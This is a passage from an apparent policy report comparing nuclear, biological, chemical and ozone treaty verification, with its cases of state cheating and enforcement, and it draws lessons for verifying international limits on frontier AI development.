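Iraq was a party to the treaty from the start, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. During the 1980s it also ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared and found it all there, but in practice they could not enter the neighbouring buildings.

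Safeguards failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme for about a decade, and it was exposed only because Iraq lost a war in 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and defectors and foreign intelligence services helped them decide where to look. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries that were taking equipment away. In September another team found the programme's papers in Baghdad, refused to give them back and spent four days surrounded in a car park. The inspectors then dismantled the programme, and UN sanctions on Iraq remained until 2003.

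The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to fix this weakness. A state that accepts it must declare activities such as uranium mining, research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors may visit other places, often within 24 hours of asking, and wipe surfaces for particles that reveal what people have been working on there. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door.

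More than 140 states have brought into force an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, but it is voluntary, and some countries with substantial nuclear industries, such as Brazil and Argentina, have long declined to adopt one. Better inspection also cannot make governments believe the results. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. The United States invaded Iraq anyway, although the IAEA's finding was correct.

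### North Korea: caught early, then gone

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Within a year, their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

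The freeze held for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a second, secret programme to enrich uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 left the treaty with immediate effect, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested its first weapon in October 2006.

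Inspectors had caught North Korea cheating more than 13 years before its first nuclear test, so the failure was in how other countries responded. American planners considered bombing the plants in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, and China did not want sanctions to bring down its neighbour. The freeze agreed later that year still delayed the plutonium programme by years. Sanctions since 2006 have made North Korea poorer but have not made it give up its weapons.

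### Libya and the Khan network

Libya joined the treaty in 1975 and began buying equipment for enriching uranium in the late 1990s. It bought from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had taken designs from his employer's Dutch partner company in the 1970s. Khan used them for Pakistan's bomb and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network combined secret cheating with relocation by ordering parts from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, and shipping them through Dubai, where controls were weak.

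Intelligence services, not IAEA inspectors, found Libya's nuclear weapons programme. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship diverted to Italy and found enrichment parts on board. Libya was already in secret talks with both governments, and it renounced the programme in December. Planes carried the most sensitive equipment to the United States within weeks. Khan confessed on television, and Pakistan pardoned him.

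In 2004 the Security Council closed part of the gap by requiring all states, including those outside the NPT, to outlaw such dealing by private persons. But in 2011 Western air forces helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

### Iran: a disputed case

An exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared Iranian nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council demanded a halt to certain activities and then imposed several rounds of sanctions.

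The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions in exchange for tight limits and closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. By June 2025 it held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, compared with the deal's ceiling of 3.67%, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The NPT itself sets no such ceiling, so a party may come close to a weapon while properly accounting for its nuclear material, which is the treaty's largest gap. Iran has always denied that it wants a bomb.

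On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, according to the IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on how inspections could resume. Iran declared that agreement over in November, after the board passed another critical resolution, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports. A second war began in February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites.

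In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, the first referral in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions, so Khaleej Times describes the step as largely symbolic.

By late November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. The IAEA had said that it could not rule out a diversion of declared material, which is weaker than finding that Iran had diverted any (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). But four Western governments said that nobody outside Iran had verified the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). The IAEA also did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant was (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military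 threat removed*).

In a memorandum published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026), Iran's mission in Vienna argues that the attacks caused the present situation and that the safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime. The four governments reply that no state may suspend safeguards on its own. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but agrees that Iran must still admit inspectors. Iran's legal case looks weak, since a state that no longer accepts the treaty's terms can withdraw from it. Its practical point is harder to dismiss, because its enemies bombed the main nuclear sites it had opened to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger in explaining why states refuse inspection. The bombing damaged Iran's plants and also left the outside world without reliable knowledge of its uranium.

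Iranian politicians are openly discussing withdrawal from the treaty. Withdrawal would require three months' notice, and a member of parliament said in October 2026 that the question was on parliament's agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that the foreign minister said on 1 November that Iran remained a member and kept its commitments. Iranian politicians have used this threat as a bargaining tool for years, so it is a poor guide to what they will do.

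### India, Pakistan and Israel: never inside

Three nuclear-armed states never signed the treaty, so it did not bind them. One of them, Israel, began building its reactor with French help in the late 1950s. American intelligence identified the reactor in 1960, and American visitors toured it over the following decade without establishing its purpose. Around 1969, the United States stopped pressing Israel about it. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

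India exploded a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and under what conditions. These conditions applied even to states outside the treaty when they needed to import equipment they couldn't make themselves. The controls slowed Pakistan but did not stop it, because Khan knew which components to order and many of them had ordinary industrial uses. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998 and faced sanctions, most of which the United States lifted within a few years. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main condition, so that it could buy civilian reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs. A state that has signed the treaty and kept to it might reasonably doubt whether it gained anything by doing so.

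### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963 John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine today. Five of them had tested weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Israel probably had a usable weapon by then too. That leaves three that acquired weapons in the nearly sixty years since, and of those only North Korea had ever joined the treaty. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991.

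Kennedy's figures are a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to describe the danger vividly. Some of the countries that worried people at the time, such as Sweden, might have decided against a bomb anyway because of its cost. This is the same selection problem that von Stein found at the IMF.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They examined whether states pursued nuclear weapons before and after ratifying the NPT, and compared them with states outside the treaty. They used each state's record of joining or refusing other treaties to estimate how willing it was to take on such commitments in general, so that they could compare members with non-members that were about equally willing. Ratification was still associated with a lower likelihood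 of pursuing nuclear weapons.

This is better evidence than a count of nuclear states, but the correction is limited because a government may gladly sign conventions on shipping and human rights and still want a bomb because it fears its neighbour. Hidden programmes may also be missing from the data, and members have more reason than non-members to hide theirs.

The rival explanation is that American protection and threats, rather than the treaty, limited the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. Washington threatened to withdraw its support, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon gave up its attempt to buy a plant for separating plutonium. Taiwan was a party to the treaty from 1970 but still worked towards a bomb. It stopped in 1988, after a senior scientist who was spying for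 the CIA defected and the Americans demanded that Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that this pressure is easy to underestimate. Since the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States have known that a weapons programme would bring sanctions, and most have not started one. The states that were sanctioned were largely those with little to lose, and sanctions seldom work on such states. The threat works where L in the deterrence formula is large, but we mostly observe sanctions being imposed where L is small.

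The evidence suggests that inspections and a powerful enforcer together kept the number of nuclear states low, though neither stopped every determined government. When Washington pressed South Korea, the treaty gave it a specific promise to demand and inspectors to check that the promise was kept. Washington had neither with Israel, and it gave up. The treaty also looks weak without pressure, as Taiwan's programme showed.

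### The conference of 2026 and the end of New START

Parties review the treaty about every five years. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to diplomats interviewed for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted that the text name Iran, and Iran refused. The negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected, and the five recognised nuclear powers had together removed specific disarmament commitments. Since these conferences decide by consensus, a state can block text that accuses it, a power Baruch had wanted to deny states in the Security Council.

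The treaty's legal obligations do not depend on these documents. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failures on letting a single regional dispute decide each outcome. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, is more worried and finds that the treaty gets strong support in speeches but weak action.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on schedule on 5 February 2026, without either side having withdrawn. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). The treaty had begun to fail earlier, when inspections stopped during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Now, for the first time since 1972, no treaty limits strategic nuclear weapons, according to the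 Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia had offered to respect the limits informally for another year but received no formal answer. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister said after the expiry that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that covers more Russian weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to negotiate reductions at this stage.

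### What carries over to AI

The nuclear rules work best where they control scarce physical things. AI chips and large data centres can be controlled in a similar way, so a group of suppliers could impose conditions even on states that refuse to join. The Iraqi case also suggests that inspectors should have access to undeclared sites from the beginning, because a state that cheats is unlikely to do so at the sites it has declared.

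Material accounting carries over less well to AI. Removing uranium from a stockpile leaves a shortfall that inspectors can detect, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place. Inspectors can count chips, but the count doesn't show what the chips were used to compute, and computation leaves no residue like the particles that inspectors can collect at nuclear sites.

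Civilian use makes both nuclear technology and AI hard to control, but the problem is worse for AI. The fuel in most nuclear power stations needs much more processing before it could be used in a weapon, and inspectors can look for that processing. A frontier model sold as a programming assistant may already have the dangerous abilities. The NPT could offer its members reactors in return for restraint, but an AI agreement that shared the most capable models would risk spreading the abilities it was meant to control.

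AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol, and developers release several generations of models in that time. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build. A given stock of chips can also do more every year, whereas a kilogram of uranium doesn't become more dangerous.

Governments may also be less willing to accept intrusive inspections of AI than of nuclear facilities. Finke attributes their acceptance of IAEA inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Finke assumes that the signatories of an AI agreement would see the risks of AI the same way, but few governments have yet acted as though they do.

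The NPT is useful even though a few states have evaded it. Other states have deterred North Korea from using its weapons since 2006, so its success in evading the treaty did not undo the benefit of having nine nuclear states instead of twenty. An agreement to pace frontier AI could also work despite a few evaders if they stayed well behind, but a ban on superintelligence might fail if even one evader succeeded.

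## Biological and chemical weapons: bans with and without inspection

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, but the treaties on biological and chemical weapons ban them for every member. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Their aims are much the same, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing them gives some idea of what inspection adds.

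The biological treaty could have included inspection. In 1969 the United States decided on its own to give up its biological weapons, and Britain then drafted a ban that covered research and provided for on-site checks. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. France at first refused to join because the treaty had no verification provisions.

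A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block any inquiry. Parties have also promised to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but the promise is not legally binding. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes verification as the layer that is still missing.

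### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union is one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, along with the United States and Britain. At the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, the programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Some belonged to the defence, agriculture and health ministries, and others to Biopreparat, a new organisation that looked civilian. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, estimated the total staff at about 70,000.

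At least seven or eight Soviet sites were factories that could start large-scale production within a year of an order. Inspectors who looked only for stockpiles would have missed much of the danger, because the Soviet Union had also shortened its breakout time.

Nobody outside Russia knows exactly why Soviet leaders did this. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the documents are still secret, and most of what we know comes from former Biopreparat staff, who were not told how the leadership made its decisions. One possible reason is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating. American agencies encouraged this belief until 1971, using a double agent who reported after 1969 that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception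 hadn't influenced the decision, but it was still reckless for a government that was keeping its promise.

### Twenty years without proof

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reviewed the American intelligence and had doubts. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the intelligence consisted mostly of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living there had noticed nothing unusual.

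After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson investigated on the spot with Russian and American colleagues. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. The American agencies had been right, but it took 15 years to prove it. The study proved that anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory, but that alone did not prove that the Soviet Union was making weapons, because the convention allows research for defence.

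The best evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. British and American leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied the programme existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it.

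He did agree to let a British and American team visit four institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on every visit, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). The two sides had negotiated the terms for so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. They kept the visitors out of some laboratories, supposedly because of quarantine, and at one institute senior officials contradicted what their technicians had just admitted. Alibek, who had taken part in the deception, confirmed it after he also left for the West. Kelly thought the visits showed that Pasechnik had told the truth, but they produced no "smoking gun", because every site could also have served a peaceful purpose.

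Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in early 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and twenty years after it had signed the treaty. In September a deputy foreign minister said that banned activities had continued until March 1992, as the Associated Press reported at the time in *Russia broke germ weapons ban*.

Russia then agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States. Western teams visited four civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but Russia never opened its military ones. The process ended in 1996 with a Russian letter that Washington didn't answer. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have again claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so nobody outside Russia could be sure that the work had ended.

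### Why the verification protocol collapsed

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that no amendment could make the draft work (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

Above all, Mahley doubted that inspectors would catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites that could be relevant to the treaty, because almost any sizable biological laboratory or plant could be used for weapons work. Under the protocol, states would declare a nearly random selection of these sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would be in the countries least likely to cheat.

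Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret project could be hidden at any of 10,000 sites in a country and that inspectors visit ten of them at random each year. They would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of visiting the right site in a given year. Under the deterrence formula, p > G/(G + L), inspection would deter no one unless the penalty exceeded 999 times the gain, even if a visit always exposed the project.

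This is a good argument against relying on random visits. But the draft also allowed investigations of suspected breaches, and investigators can go to sites identified by a defector or a satellite photograph. Fifteen months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first visit to his institute, partly because the governments had to negotiate every detail. Rules agreed in advance might have made the delay much shorter.

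Defensive work is also hard to tell from offensive work, because a laboratory that develops protection against biological weapons has to study the threat. The United States had the largest declared defence programme and feared that inspectors would expose its secrets. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American defence projects that some experts thought violated the treaty (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). Some observers concluded that Washington had rejected the protocol to avoid scrutiny.

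Drug companies also had secrets to protect. When Russian inspectors wanted to visit two Pfizer sites in 1994, the company agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to endanger commercial secrets, but the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection seven years later. Evans Medical, a British vaccine company, coped comfortably with a similar visit with help from government advisers.

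Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Mahley was probably right that the protocol would have missed a well-hidden programme. But rejecting it left the treaty without inspections, and the United States had no comparable replacement ready. That November it proposed alternatives, several of them national laws and codes of conduct. In December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to end, it also demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. China, Iran, Pakistan and several other states had also held up the protocol by resisting a move to the final phase of the talks.

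In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its verification. UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC* (2023), written to help the group, found no clear agreement on what verification would mean for this treaty. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to approve even two lesser bodies, one to track scientific advances and one to support technical assistance to members.

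In September 2025, Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance, though his words seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges the parties to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. The advice is sensible, but AI can at best help with part of the problem. It could search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for anything odd, but it can't reveal what happens inside a laboratory that a government keeps closed.

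### Inspectors for chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their weapons and the factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors watch. They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The inspectors work for the Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. The main countries that have not joined are North Korea, Egypt and Israel.

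By 2023 the members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stockpiles, as the Russian outlet The Insider reported in July 2026. Part of this would have happened anyway, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which held most of the weapons, had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. But destruction took decades and cost billions of dollars, and inspection let each side see that the other was going through with it.

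Inspectors also visit the chemical industry. According to the American Chemical Society, they had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014, including visits to over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These routine inspections are cooperative and only check whether a declaration is correct.

Mahley thought inspection was hopeless for biological weapons, but explained why it suits chemical weapons better. The ingredients for chemical weapons also have civilian uses, but they are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons companies make them at a limited number of recognisable plants. States can list those plants, and inspectors can visit them regularly. An unlisted plant, if found, is suspicious in itself.

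The Chemical Weapons Convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which any member can demand at short notice anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without requesting one. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that the inspection cleared it.

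Syria was an obvious case for a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed suspected chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead and questions whether one of the targets was well chosen. An inspection could have tested the suspicions about the sites, or Syria could have incriminated itself by obstructing it. Several proposals for AI treaties would include the same right to request inspections, but that right won't deter cheating if governments are unwilling to use it.

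### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes. On 21 August that year, rockets filled with nerve agent had hit Ghouta, in the Damascus suburbs, killing more than 1,400 people by one widely cited count. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility but declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By mid-2014, ships had carried about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of the country.

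Inspectors suspected from 2014 that the declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't search freely in a country at war whose government was deceiving them. Chemical attacks continued, and in 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry. The OPCW can decide by majority vote, however, and in 2018 its members gave its staff the power to name those responsible. In 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The only penalty the members could add was to suspend Syria's voting rights, which they did in 2021, but this was too small a loss to matter to a government fighting to survive.

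Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government opened the country to inspectors. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). The OPCW has reason to believe that Syria had about 100 further sites. Fernando Arias, then its director, said the discoveries confirmed what his staff had been saying since 2014 (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In early November they found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. By late November Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

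Inspection did not disarm Assad completely, but it removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that his army, or the Islamic State group, might otherwise have used during the following decade of war. As in North Korea, inspectors also detected the cheating years before anyone stopped it, which in Syria took a rebellion.

The OPCW is short of money just when it finally has access. In November 2026 its new director, Sabrina Dallafior, said members owed about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she had asked all departments to pause operational work.

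### Russia after its stockpile was gone

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, under OPCW supervision. Less than six months later, somebody used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, came into contact with the poison that summer and died. Britain holds Russian agents responsible. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered in October 2026, also attributes the 2020 nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny to Russia and says that Russia very probably killed him with another toxin in 2024. It accuses Russian forces of systematically using riot-control agents in Ukraine, which the convention forbids in warfare. Russia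 denies the accusations.

If Britain is right, Russia kept or made a small amount of nerve agent while inspectors correctly recorded the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes. An inspectorate designed to find arsenals is unlikely to detect the small quantity needed for a few murders. This would be a serious breach of a treaty meant to prevent chemical warfare, but it wouldn't make the destruction of the stockpiles worthless.

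### Did the ban restrain anyone who could cheat?

No state is known to have used biological weapons in war since the convention took effect, although the Soviet Union could have. The ban might have created a shared belief that using such weapons is unacceptable, and this might have restrained even a government that was secretly breaking the treaty. But states might also have held back because disease is hard to control on a battlefield and an attack on a nuclear power could bring nuclear retaliation. The United States and Britain gave up their programmes before the treaty existed, so their record doesn't show that the treaty restrained them.

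Violators hide what they do, which suggests they expect exposure to harm them. The Soviet Union gave its biological weapons programme a civilian front, and Assad's government denied every chemical attack. Secrecy also makes a programme harder to run and creates potential defectors. But the norm against these weapons didn't stop the Soviet Union from employing tens of thousands of people on forbidden work or Assad from using chemical weapons on his own population.

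Inspection therefore seems to have mattered most for large stockpiles and factories. The chemical treaty eliminated the declared ones, and its inspectors noticed inconsistencies in Syria's account. The biological treaty had no means of checking even a programme with 70,000 staff. Still, insisting on inspectors in 1972 might have been a mistake, because the Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory and might not have signed. Without the treaty, Britain and the United States would have had no promise to hold Gorbachev and Yeltsin to.

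### Which of the two does AI resemble?

Frontier AI resembles chemical weapons in how visible its production is. Few data centres have the chips and electricity for a frontier training run. States could list them, and a large unlisted one would be suspicious, like Mahley's undeclared chemical plant.

AI is closer to biology in its civilian uses. The same data centre can train a medical assistant or a system that a treaty forbids, and the same model can serve both purposes. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, much as defence laboratories study biological threats, so a cheat could pass off forbidden work as safety research. AI companies also have at least as much reason as Pfizer to keep inspectors away from their methods.

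For now, chemical weapons are probably the more useful comparison, provided the rule limits the size of training runs. If a treaty banned training AI "for dangerous purposes", inspectors would have to judge intentions, which the teams that visited Biopreparat could not do. If it banned every training run above a certain amount of compute, whatever its purpose, inspectors would mainly have to find large data centres and check how much computing they did. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants chose the same approach for uranium plants in 1946. But as training methods improve, thousands of ordinary data centres might eventually be able to do the forbidden work, and inspectors would then have the same trouble finding a cheat that Mahley foresaw for biology.

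## Ozone-depleting gases and oil from ships: how violations were found or prevented

Two pollution treaties give better evidence about evasion than weapons inspections do, because nobody knows how much cheating the weapons inspectors missed. Scientists can measure ozone-depleting gases in the air, so they can estimate how much of a banned gas escaped after the ban. The treaty covering oil from tankers contains two kinds of rule with the same purpose, and shipowners obeyed one far better than the other.

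### The ozone bargain

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) limits how much of these gases each country may produce and consume, where

consumption = production + imports − exports

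A government can work this out from factory and customs records, without checking anybody's refrigerator.

The first limits were modest. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had more time, with requirements to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

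An unusual voting rule helped the parties move this fast. A two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a gas that the Protocol already covers, if that majority includes majorities of both the industrial and the developing countries. The change binds every party, even those that voted against it. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but no single government could count on being able to block a change. This rule is closer to supranational law than most treaties are. Adding a new gas still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

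The Protocol also gave states a commercial reason to join. UNEP's *Article 4* required each party, from 1 January 1990, to ban imports of the main CFCs from any state that had not joined. The parties later banned exports to such states and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party could still make CFCs but could export them only to other non-parties, and that market shrank with each new member. The parties could exempt a non-party only if it showed that it was keeping to the same limits.

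China and India still refused to join unless richer countries helped with the cost. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other gases. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, the fund can pay for it, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. Industrial countries have paid more than $4 billion into the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations is now a party.

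A committee of ten parties deals with breaches. Any party can report another party or itself. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend privileges under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the gases with members. In 1995 Russia and several other former Soviet states said they would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted Russia's exports and made financial help conditional on progress. Donors then paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000, almost five years late. Chayes and Chayes blamed this sort of breach on a lack of means. The procedure suits governments that want help, but it depends on someone reporting the breach.

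### Smuggling in the 1990s

The different deadlines created a black market. From 1996, companies in industrial countries could make or import almost no new CFCs, while factories in China and India still produced them legally. Millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and a federal tax made the remaining legal supply even more expensive. Smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, which was still legal to import, or declared that it was only passing through to another country. In Miami in the mid-1990s, officials ranked CFCs second only to illegal drugs among smuggled goods by value.

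Common estimates put the illegal trade at 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a year worldwide, or 2% to 3% of the roughly one million tonnes used each year before the Protocol. These figures are little better than guesses, because smugglers don't report their shipments. In 1997 the parties agreed to license imports and exports, a system that the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes as mandatory. Officials could then compare one country's export records with another's import records. Demand also fell as drivers scrapped their old cars or converted the air conditioners. Smuggling delayed part of the phase-out in rich countries, but CFC use there still collapsed.

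### How scientists noticed the missing decline

A much larger violation was discovered after the ban became worldwide. It involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Because the gas leaks slowly out of old foam, emissions should have fallen gradually for decades after production stopped.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) uses measurements from stations far from any factory. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017.

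The way to get from concentrations to emissions is simple in outline:

emissions = amount the atmosphere destroys + change in the amount it holds

In the mid-2010s the air held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or roughly 5.3 million tonnes. At the study's assumed average lifetime of 57.5 years, the atmosphere destroys about 92,000 tonnes a year. The total was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have been about 69,000 tonnes a year. The study's own model gives 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, compared with 54,000 ± 3,000 for 2002 to 2012. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%.

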